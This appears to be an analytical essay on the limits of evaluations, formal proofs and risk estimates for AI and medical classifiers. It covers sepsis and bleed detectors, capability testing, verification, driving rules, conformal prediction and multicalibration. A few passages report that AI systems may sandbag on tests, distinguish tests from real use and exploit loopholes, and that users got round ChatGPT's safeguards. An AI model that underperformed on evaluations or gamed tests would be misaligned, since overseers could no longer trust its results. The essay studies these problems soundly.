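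How researchers count the predictions can matter as much as where they test. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the model, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays at hospitals near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 when they took the highest score for each stay, but 0.62 when they judged the predictions hour by hour, as staff would receive them, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Using only the highest score makes the model look better partly because patients without sepsis usually leave within hours, which gives the model less time to raise a false alarm.

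In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) ran three approved bleed detectors on the same 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm hospital. The scans contained 176 bleeds, of which the products found 61.4%, 63.6% and 90.3%. The first radiologist to read each scan, typically a trainee, found 86.4%, and the second, who was fully qualified, found 95.5%.

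The suppliers had all trained their products on scans from several institutions and makes of scanner, so varied training data did not guarantee a good result in Stockholm. Even the best product missed 17 bleeds, about one in ten. The invented hospital's limit of one in a thousand is much stricter than any of these products achieved, and stricter than the radiologists achieved. All the true rates may be slightly worse, because nobody rechecked the scans that both radiologists and all three products had called negative.

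*Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (2025) also reports detection rates that vary widely, from 68% to 100%. Some tools did worse when researchers followed new patients than when they used old scans. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (2026), the software found 84% of bleeds during routine emergency work, while trainee radiologists found 96.4%.

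Shortcuts also affect tests of newer models. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 multiple-choice questions that each came with a medical image. The model scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. Some questions may be answerable by sound reasoning from the written case alone. *MedQA-MM* (2026), which examines six sets of such questions, also describes clues unrelated to medicine, such as an unusually specific answer option. A high score on these tests therefore does not establish that a model can interpret a patient's scan.

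### General-purpose models

People can use general-purpose models such as GPT-5 for many tasks, including ones that the developers never thought of. Unlike a hospital, which can list its scanners and count its patients, the developers have no list of future uses from which to draw a representative test.

For dangerous uses, developers instead test what a model can do, for example whether it can break into a computer system. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that such tests establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. Completing a task shows that the model can do it, but a model that fails might still succeed with the right instructions, tools or further training, and evaluators have no known way to rule that out.

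Their main example concerns buffer overflows, a common security flaw in software. In one evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

By the 3/*n* rule, if a model fails 3,000 independent attempts with one set of tools, its success rate with those tools is probably below 0.1%. But the result places no limit on its success rate with better tools, just as the test on old scanners places no limit on the miss rate with a new one.

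Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators can test only for the dangers they think of. They also doubt that evaluators can reliably predict the dangers of future models by testing current ones. Developers hope to see weaker, related abilities before a dangerous one appears, but both could appear together. Barnett and Thiergart worry most about systems that act on their own and pursue goals their developers did not intend. Such a system might use abilities that evaluators failed to find, or deliberately do badly on the test.

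The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which is backed by more than 30 countries and international organizations, describes an "evaluation gap" in which tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It says that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed.

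Bengio and colleagues find that test scores often overstate a model's practical usefulness, because real work is messier than a test. Scores can also understate what a model can do with better tools, as Barnett and Thiergart's example shows.

Evidence about harm in the real world is also incomplete. Bengio and colleagues find little systematic data on how common or severe crimes involving AI-generated content are. They are uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in computer security. They also find it hard to judge how much the need for materials still limits someone trying to build a biological weapon with a model's advice. A capability test cannot fill these gaps because they concern criminals, defenders and laboratories.

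### Decisions without an upper bound

A developer may not need a strict upper bound on what a model can do if there is good reason to think that people who might misuse it will fail, and that someone will notice in time if they succeed.

Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this reply. They write that evaluators can in principle assess the risk of misuse if they are better than attackers at drawing out dangerous capabilities. Evaluators can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training or the ability to train it further on the dangerous task. If experts with these advantages fail, an amateur without them will probably fail too. This inference is weaker for a hostile government, and it does not hold if attackers steal the model and can modify it themselves. Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that evaluations did not yet meet these conditions.

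A wide safety margin allows for some improvement after the test, but GPT-4 Turbo shows that even a tenfold margin may be too small. If a developer had decided that a model becomes dangerous once it can exploit half of the flaws, the model's 5% score would have seemed well below the limit, yet better scaffolding alone took it past that limit. Developers can also add safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did so in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons.

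Monitoring can reveal what the tests missed. The hospital could have a radiologist read every cleared scan later the same day, count the misses, and stop using the classifier if there were too many. It could also use the software only on scanners that the test covered. The developer of a general-purpose model can watch for misuse and withdraw access, but only while it controls the model. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall a model once they have published its parameters, and people can then run it where nobody is monitoring it. Monitoring also helps little if the first failure is catastrophic.

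Bengio and colleagues recommend several layers of protection because each layer has weaknesses. The layers help most if they fail for different reasons, but the experiment with 27 versions of one program showed that people cannot assume they will.

The reply is therefore fairly strong for misuse by people with limited resources, if the developer keeps control of the model. It is much weaker for a system that acts on its own, because evaluators cannot assume they are better than the system at finding and using its abilities. Even for misuse, the conclusion depends on facts about attackers, security and monitoring that tests of the model do not provide.

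### What more data would solve

More data would solve the problem of the missing scanner. If the developer adds about 160 bleeds from the new scanner, so that its share of the test matches its 5% share in use, and the classifier misses none, the upper bound on the overall miss rate returns to about 0.1%. But for patients on that scanner alone, the bound is still about 1.9%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 bleeds from it.

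More varied training data can also improve the model. Zech and colleagues' network trained on data from two hospitals had an AUC of 0.815 on the Indiana data, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the networks trained on data from one. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the difference could be due to chance. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their experiment with a larger model pretrained on far more images, and accuracy on pixelated photographs rose from 19.7% to 55.5%. But the copies of the model still differed much more on some distorted photographs than on ordinary ones, so underspecification remained.

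Collecting more of the same data does not remove a shortcut. Most photographs of cows show grass, and Geirhos and colleagues note that very large datasets still contain such regularities. A developer needs examples that break the pattern, such as cows on a beach or bleeds from a clinic where bleeds are rare. Somebody must suspect the pattern before looking for these examples, and that usually takes knowledge of the subject, such as how cows live or how clinics differ.

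More data also does not correct wrong labels, such as those that result when radiologists overlook small bleeds. Epic could not have learned from more billing codes which patients really had sepsis.

Conditions can also change after the data are collected. Wong and colleagues note that sepsis alerts may lead doctors to order antibiotics and tests at different times, which changes the records that researchers use to evaluate the model. The hospital can test its classifier on every scanner it owns today, but it will have to test again when it buys a new one.

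## What mathematical proofs about a model cover

A mathematical proof can cover every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has collected, whereas a test gives evidence about the cases in it and others like them. Researchers have proved such results about trained models, driving rules and ordinary software. These proofs are a serious objection to Brodie's claim that no technique can prove the absence of risk.

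Mathematical proofs about a model all have the form "if the assumptions hold, this failure cannot happen". How much they contribute to safety depends on what share of the possible harm that failure accounts for, and on whether the assumptions are true in the real world.

### Small changes to an image

An attacker can usually fool an image classifier with a change too small for people to notice. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a guarantee against such changes. In randomized smoothing, the software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common label.

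Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*₁ the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and *p*₂ the probability that it gets the runner-up. The label then stays the same under any change to the image smaller than

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Since 99% of the area under the curve lies below 2.33, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and, by symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness across all pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white.

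Suppose the hospital's software uses σ = 0.5, and 99% of the noisy copies of a scan get the label "no bleed" while 1% get "bleed". Then *R* is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. A change of that size could alter a thousand pixels by about 9 steps each on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

The guarantee works because changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the move is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies labelled "no bleed" cannot fall far. Cohen and colleagues calculated how far it could fall for the least favourable classifier, and found that "no bleed" remains the most common label as long as the change is smaller than *R*. The formula therefore holds for any classifier, so it is possible to prove something about the output of a huge neural network even if nobody understands how the network works.

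Nobody can compute *p*₁ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, accepting a chance of up to one in a thousand that a certificate was wrong. Each certificate therefore relies on a statistical test much like the hospital's. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the 3/*n* rule, with 6.9 in place of 3 for the higher confidence, gives an upper bound of 0.007% on the probability of any other label, and *R* is about 3.8σ. But this test avoids the problem of the missing scanner, because the software generates the noise itself and the copies are certain to come from the distribution in the formula.

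The early results were modest. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, one smoothed classifier labelled 67% of the photographs correctly, and 49% of the photographs had both a correct label and a certified radius of at least 0.5. For a radius of 3, the best classifier reached 12%. Each certificate took 110 seconds. Five years later, *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) still called smoothing the strongest certification method and named slowness as its main weakness.

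A certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same when the scan changes slightly. If the classifier misses a bleed, it is also guaranteed to miss it on slightly altered versions of the scan. The guaranteed range is also narrow. On a scan of 512 by 512 pixels, brightening every pixel by one step out of 255 is a change of size 2.0, which no radiologist would notice but which is outside the radius of 1.16. Larger images tolerate more noise, which allows a larger radius, but a new scanner or a tilted head changes an image far more than this. The certificate protects the hospital against slight tampering with scans, which is not its main worry.

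### Analyzing the network itself

Other tools take a range for each input and calculate, layer by layer, how large or small the network's outputs could become, without using random samples. If these limits are too loose to show whether the network meets a stated requirement, many tools split the range into smaller pieces and repeat the calculation. A tool ends with a proof that no input in the range breaks the requirement, an input that does break it, or no answer if time runs out.

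Tools for verifying neural networks compete every year on a common set of problems. The 2026 contest had 3,618 problems, each with a network, a requirement and a time limit. Even so, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) says that the verification of neural networks "remains an open problem".

Size is part of the reason. The contest included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 18 problems about it. Vision transformers, which share their basic design with today's language models, are hard to verify, so the designers of one set of problems used two small ones with about 70,000 parameters each and two or three layers. They classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and the tools only had to prove that changing each pixel by at most one brightness step would not cause an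 error. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the developer of a software-testing library, calls even a model with a few billion parameters far too large for these tools to verify usefully. The tools may improve quickly, though. A team at Stony Brook University took two months to build the tool that came second in 2026, with an AI model writing most of the code.

Rounding causes a further gap, because many verification methods treat a network's numbers as exact, whereas computers round them. Different software can compute slightly different outputs for the same input, so Ladner and colleagues found no way to judge inputs very close to a boundary consistently across all machines. The contest's organizers run every claimed counterexample on one fixed version of the software, which makes the results repeatable but does not close the gap.

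The hardest part of proving something about an image classifier is stating the requirement, because nobody can write an equation for "a scan that shows a bleed". By contrast, one set of contest problems concerns a network for avoiding aircraft collisions that takes only five numbers as inputs, so engineers can write down which outputs are acceptable for which ranges of inputs.

Another set of problems avoids this difficulty by using a second network, which generates camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance. Four other numbers control the surroundings. The network under test estimates the distance from the image, and the tool has to prove that the estimate is close to the chosen distance throughout a range. A proof covers every image the generator can produce in that range, which is far more than a test could cover. But developers trained the generator on data too, so somebody has to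 show that its images resemble what a camera on the road would record. Brodie's premise that nobody can prove a dataset is representative therefore applies to the generator.

### A driving rule

Makers of driverless cars face the enormous test distances that Kalra and Paddock calculated, and they would have to start again after each software change. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driving technology company, proposed a different approach for the part of the system that decides how to drive. Their approach, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, turns the duty to drive carefully into mathematical rules, and they proved that a car that follows these rules will not cause an accident.

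The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. The worst case is that it suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind is still accelerating and needs time to react. The minimum safe gap is

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*)

or zero if this is negative. In the formula, *v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* that of the front car, ρ is the reaction time, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, *b* is the least braking it will then apply, and *B* is the hardest braking expected of the front car. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

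Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s² and the two braking rates are 4 and 8 m/s². The gap must then be at least

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

The proof works by induction. As long as the gap is safe, there is no collision. When the gap stops being safe, the rear car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula sets the safe gap just long enough to prevent a collision during this time. If the rear car has stopped, it may not move off until the gap is safe. The argument then repeats, so it covers a journey of any length and any software that obeys the rule, which no amount of test driving could do.

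The proof requires that the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s² and never reverses, and that the rear car can always brake at 4 m/s², even on ice. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the gap must be 45.4 metres. If it could stop instantly, the gap would have to be 65.4 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that such extreme caution would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values, since these determine what one driver may assume about another. Choosing them is partly a decision about how much risk people will accept.

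The car must also measure the gap correctly. Suppose its sensors report 45 metres when the gap is 35. At 45 metres the car would be obeying the rule, so it does not slow down. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 25 metres, which leaves the rear car 60 metres to stop. In the worst case the rule allows for, the rear car needs 65.4 metres, so it hits the stationary car at about 24 km/h. The proof is still correct, but it covers only decisions based on correct distances.

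Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues know this and treat sensing errors separately. They argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to check the sensing against a target of one death per billion hours, if at least two independent systems detect each object. This argument again assumes independence, which did not hold when researchers ran 27 versions of one program.

The rule also leaves out some accidents by design. A car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop one of them from hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim to guarantee only that their car never causes an accident, so its passengers can still die in crashes caused by others.

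### Proofs that software will not crash

Conventional software allows more ambitious proofs. Engineers write a specification, a mathematical statement of what a program must or must not do, and then a proof that the program meets it. A second program, called a proof checker, verifies every step. Writing such a proof used to take experts years, but AI models can now do it. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model sometimes writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

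Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest such effort, a collaboration with the company Theorem. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The proofs concern 239 small test programs built from these libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs establish that each program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

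There are too many inputs of that size to test them all. Developers had already tested the libraries by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude, while working on the proofs, found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one that let certain inputs overflow a program's memory. The proofs are about 180 million lines long, too long for anyone to check by hand, so people have to trust the proof checker.

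They also have to trust the model of the computer. Anthropic's proofs are about RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design, and a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, repeats Anthropic's caution that most people run these libraries on other processors and with a different standard library. Leip's team has proved a security property of a program for x86, the design in most desktop computers. The proof covers only one specific processor and assumes that the system never refuses the program memory and that nothing outside interferes with it. For a similar project, the Ethereum Foundation lists what people must trust, including the processor's specification, the translation of the code into the checker's language, and the wording of the theorems.

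A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers, such as ten times the correct dose of a drug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, in which a program breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work, rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools detect. Proofs can rule out some wrong answers if there is a precise account of the right ones. For example, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a program for compressing data, conforms to its published standard. No such standard exists for finding bleeds on scans. Even if the hospital had a proof that its software computes the network's score exactly as designed, the network could still miss a bleed.

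### When the statement is wrong

Even where experts can write a specification, they may get it wrong, and a proof checker cannot detect the error because it only compares the program with the specification. Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in a verified cryptography library from Cryspen. Two were in the mathematical specification, and the third was in a proof that Cryspen's documentation described as complete. The two companies were in a public dispute at the time, and Cryspen had written that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

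The risk grows when AI writes the specification too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how researchers asked a model to translate a deliberately false arithmetic statement into formal logic. The statement was "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51", although the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The model added the condition that *x* is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible condition, so the model's version could be proved even though the original was false.

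Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, but they cite outside research for the scale of the problem. In one study, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematics passed the software's checks, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, AI models' formal descriptions of real computer systems scored close to 100% for correct grammar but about 46% for matching what the system's code did. Tolmach and Klaus conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. This closely resembles Brodie's argument that the link between an analysis and the domain problem needs separate support.

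### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend such proofs from programs to everything an AI system does. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose giving an AI system a safety guarantee with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines the acceptable effects, which society would ideally decide on collectively. Assuming the world behaves as the model describes, a verifier then either proves that the system meets the specification or gives an upper bound on the probability that it does not. The rule for following another car is a small example. The limits on speed and braking are the world model, the specification forbids hitting the car in front, and the inductive proof serves as the verifier.

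The proposal is motivated by doubts about testing. Experts evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect powerful AI to create situations with no precedent in the data. They compare the field to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, but bridge engineers cannot apply their theory without also measuring the strength of their steel and the loads on their bridges.

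The main criticism is of the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on a forum for AI safety researchers, argues that formal proofs need fully specified rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set. Even with such rules, a verifier would need more accurate data about the starting conditions than anyone could collect.

Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, wrote in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that he agreed with most of its specific points but drew different conclusions. He expected much more powerful adversaries within a decade, which would make strong guarantees more valuable. He also expected AI systems to become much better at mathematics. The software proofs of 2026 support his expectation about mathematics, but they do little to address the criticism, because making proofs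 easier to produce does not make a world model more accurate.

The world model need not be complete if it errs on the side of caution, an approach Dalrymple and colleagues recommend where feasible. The driving rule, for example, needs only a limit on how hard drivers can brake, not a theory of why they brake. More caution requires a longer gap between cars, up to 65.4 metres in the example, and someone still has to measure how hard real cars brake.

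This answer is fairly convincing where a few physical quantities determine the harm. It is much weaker for a system that advises patients or writes software for strangers, because nobody knows which limits on human behaviour could take the place of the braking rate. The specification is also harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" and "cause" are difficult to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once in case one is inadequate.

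### What remains of Brodie's claim

Brodie's claim is too strong if "risk" includes the risk of a single stated failure. Under certain assumptions, people can prove that a network never gives a forbidden output on inputs within a given range, or that a program never crashes on inputs below a given size. If those assumptions are true and such a failure is the only way the system could hurt anyone, the proof rules out the risk.

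Someone must still show that both conditions are met. In Brodie's terms, a proof can establish that a model meets its result specification, but not that the specification fits the domain problem. To prove that its classifier never clears a patient who has a bleed, the hospital would first need a mathematical description of every scan that such a patient could produce. Doctors would then have to check that description against patients whose bleeds they had confirmed by other means, such as surgery or a later scan.

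## Why risk in a single case is hard to estimate

Suppose the hospital has used its classifier for several years, and later checks have found a few misses. The classifier missed 0.05% of all bleeds, 0.2% of those in patients over 80, 0.03% of those in patients on blood thinners (perhaps because their bleeds are larger) and 1% of those on blurred scans. The patient in the scanner tonight is 84, takes blood thinners and blurred the scan by moving her head. If she has a bleed, it belongs to all four groups, so the chance that the classifier misses it could be any of these figures, and the highest is more than 30 times the lowest.

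Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The probability of an event can change with the way people classify it, and the data do not determine which classification is correct. Matching earlier patients to her on more details makes the group more like her, but it also makes the estimate less certain because fewer patients remain. With enough details, none do. Suppose only two earlier patients with bleeds were over 80, took blood thinners and had blurred scans, and the classifier caught both bleeds. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 78%.

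### Group rates and individual risks

In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid suggests that the figure came from the website of a genetic testing company, which gave a risk of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. That figure described people with such a mutation as a group, and Jolie also belonged to many other groups.

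Dawid also imagines a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. One estimate of his risk of failing is the share of his other exams that he has failed, and another is the share of other students who fail statistics. Both estimates are reasonable, but they will usually differ. Someone with everyone's results could allow for both Karl's ability and the difficulty of the exam, but the mathematics is hard. Even then, Karl's confidence may rise or fall with each result, so his risk may change from one attempt to the next.

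Dawid finds little evidence that adding more and more detail would make the estimates settle on one value, which he calls the "deep" risk. With enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air, even a coin toss might become predictable, and its deep probability would then be 0 or 1.

People who define probability as a frequency in a group face this problem, but the philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that other definitions have their own versions of it. These include probability as a degree of belief and probability as a tendency of the thing itself.

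### Calibrated models that disagree

Developers often check a model's risk estimates by testing its calibration. A model is calibrated if about 10% of the cases it assigns a 10% risk have the outcome, and the same holds for every other risk it assigns.

Suppose 10% of the hospital's patients with head injuries have a bleed, with a rate of 2% in the younger half and 18% in the older half. Model A gives everyone a risk of 10%. Model B uses age, and gives the younger half 2% and the older half 18%. Both models are calibrated, but an older patient's risk is 10% or 18%, depending on the model. A model that gave 100% to every patient with a bleed and 0% to everyone else would also be calibrated.

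Accuracy helps to choose between models A and B. A common measure is the squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, with a bleed counted as 1 and no bleed as 0. It is 0.090 for model A and 0.084 for model B, so B is better. Suppose that model C ignores age and estimates a 2% risk for the half of patients who take no blood thinners and an 18% risk for the half who do. The table divides the patients into four groups of equal size.

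| Group | Patients with a bleed | Model B (age) | Model C (blood thinners) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, no blood thinners | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Younger, blood thinners | 3% | 2% | 18% |
| Older, no blood thinners | 3% | 18% | 2% |
| Older, blood thinners | 33% | 18% | 18% |

Models B and C are both calibrated and have the same squared error, but they assign different risks to half of the patients. Neither calibration nor accuracy shows whether an older patient who takes no blood thinners has a risk of 18% or 2%.

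### Predictive multiplicity

Equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. Underspecification can cause this even when the models use the same inputs. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained four types of image classifier on five kinds of medical image. For each combination, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting values of their last layer, for a total of 1,000 models. A statistical test could distinguish only two of the 1,000 from the best model in their group.

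The researchers then counted the cases where the 50 copies did not all give the same diagnosis. The share of such cases ranged from 1.2% for one type of classifier on images of blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound scans. This count includes cases where only one copy disagrees with the other 49, so two copies chosen at random would disagree less often. The copies may also differ in quality more than the test could detect. For one type of classifier, accuracy on the breast scans varied by up to 16 percentage points between copies.

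Copies of a more accurate model tend to disagree less. A larger version of one classifier raised average accuracy on the breast scans from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of cases on which all copies agreed rose by 12.8 points. On chest X-rays, where the larger version was no more accurate, agreement hardly changed. Lockfisch and colleagues also recommend running several copies and sending the cases on which they disagree to an expert. This cannot catch every error, because the copies all gave the same wrong diagnosis for some images.

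*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of models that predict reoffending, concludes that disagreement between models may be a much less severe problem than worst-case analysis suggests, because many different models can make largely the same predictions. But *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier research which found that the disagreement was greatest for people near the boundary between two decisions and that it disproportionately affected minorities.

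### Conformal prediction

Instead of a single estimate, a method called conformal prediction gives a range that contains the true value with a guaranteed probability. It works with any model, however inscrutable. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who wants to predict how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. With invented numbers and a target of 90%, the simplest version has four steps:

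1. Divide the records of past patients into two sets, and fit a model to the first.
2. Use the model to predict the outcomes in the second set, say 99 patients, and note the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors by size and take the 90th smallest. With *n* patients in the second set and a permitted failure rate of α, this is error number (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up.
4. Add this error to the prediction for the new patient, and subtract it, to get the range. If the error is 2.5 units and the model predicts a fall of 12.5, the range is 10 to 15.

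The proof requires the new patient to be *exchangeable* with the 99, which means every ordering of the 100 patients is equally likely. The new patient's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, the range contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α. A poor model only makes the range wider. The guarantee can fail under distribution shift, because the new patient is then not exchangeable with the others.

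This probability, however, is an average over all patients. If the ranges are right for everyone in nine-tenths of the population and wrong for everyone in the remaining tenth, coverage is

0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%

The guarantee therefore holds even though the method fails every patient in that tenth. Barber and colleagues give a similar example, in which a doctor's ranges are right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25.

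### Why no method covers every individual

A patient would prefer a guarantee that holds for people exactly like her. Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can provide one without assumptions about the distribution of the data. Barber and colleagues restate the theorem for a method whose ranges are guaranteed to contain the true value with probability at least 1 − α, for almost every combination of characteristics and whatever the distribution. Those ranges must have infinite average length for almost every combination that has zero probability of recurring exactly. If weight or blood pressure is measured precisely, almost every patient has such a combination. For a yes-or-no question, the counterpart of an infinite range is the answer "bleed or no bleed", which is always right but gives the patient no information.

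A patient's risk is hard to estimate because the records almost certainly contain nobody exactly like her. Without further assumptions, her outcome could differ by any amount from those of patients who closely resemble her, so no finite range can be relied on to contain it. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the same limit in a different way.

Statisticians can avoid this limit by assuming that similar patients tend to have similar outcomes. Coverage for individuals then approaches the target as they collect more data. They cannot establish this assumption for every patient from the records alone, but knowledge of how the drug works may support it.

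A guarantee for every sufficiently large group is not much easier to achieve. Suppose a method must cover at least 95% of any group that makes up a tenth or more of the patients, however the group is chosen. A method can do this by covering 99.5% of all patients, because even if every failure fell within the same tenth of patients, failures would make up only 5% of that tenth. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better, so the ranges have to be very wide.

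### Coverage and calibration by group

The task becomes feasible if people list the groups in advance. For instance, the hospital can apply conformal prediction separately to patients over 80 and guarantee 90% coverage within that group. A margin as wide as the largest of *n* past errors covers a new patient's outcome with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), so a 90% guarantee needs at least nine past patients in the group, and a 95% guarantee needs at least 19.

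Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, tested this approach on forecasts of how Alzheimer's disease progresses, such as changes in brain proteins and memory. They compared two standard methods, a single calibration for all patients and a separate one for each group. In 57 of 68 combinations of high-risk group, model and predicted outcome, at least one method fell short of the target by more than a percentage point.

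The two methods failed for different reasons. In one study, the single calibration covered only 83% of visits by patients with severe symptoms, against a target of 90%, because forecasts for them had more large errors. More data from the whole population would not correct this. Separate calibration failed where groups were small. It covered only 58% of visits by people with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, against a target of 95%. Both coverage figures are imprecise because they come from fewer than 50 visits each.

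Zhong and colleagues largely solved both problems by making better use of the data from small groups and setting a minimum width for the ranges. Coverage for the patients with severe symptoms rose to 90%, but their ranges became about twice as wide as those from a single calibration. Calibrating for each individual is less promising. In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026), which used hospital records, this often made the sets of possible answers much larger, and the results depended more on how the data were randomly divided.

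Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, does something similar for risk estimates. It requires a model to be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. Model B gives older patients who take no blood thinners an 18% risk of a bleed, but only 3% have one, so it fails for that group. A developer can correct such errors one group at a time. To pass for all four groups in the table, a model must give them risks of about 1%, 3%, 3% and 33%.

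These methods replace an average over everyone with averages over groups that somebody thought to list. They would have warned the hospital about older patients on blood thinners, but would not have shown how risk varies within that group. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) points out that two multicalibrated models can still disagree about many individuals. Only perfect calibration for every possible group, including groups of one, would guarantee that a model gives each patient's true risk, and that would take many observations of every possible kind of patient.

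### Testing two models against each other

Roth and colleagues found a way to use disagreement between two models to correct them. Suppose the models' risk estimates differ by more than *g* for a share *d* of patients. The first model gives the higher estimate for some of these patients, and the second does for the rest. One of these two groups must contain at least *d*/2 of all patients. Within that group, the models' average estimates differ by more than *g*, so at least one average is wrong by *g*/2 or more. Data on enough patients in the group will show which one.

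The developer then corrects that model by adding the average error to its estimates for the group. This reduces its squared error by the group's share of all patients times the square of the correction, which is at least

(*d*/2) × (*g*/2)² = *dg*²/8

The developer repeats the process until the models rarely disagree. The process has to end because each round lowers one model's squared error, which cannot fall below zero.

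For models B and C, two rounds are enough. Their estimates differ for older patients who take no blood thinners, of whom 3% have a bleed. Model B's estimate of 18% is therefore much too high, and the developer lowers it to 3%. Model C's estimate of 18% for younger patients on blood thinners is also much too high. Correcting both estimates lowers each model's squared error from 0.084 to 0.078, and the two models' estimates then never differ by more than one percentage point.

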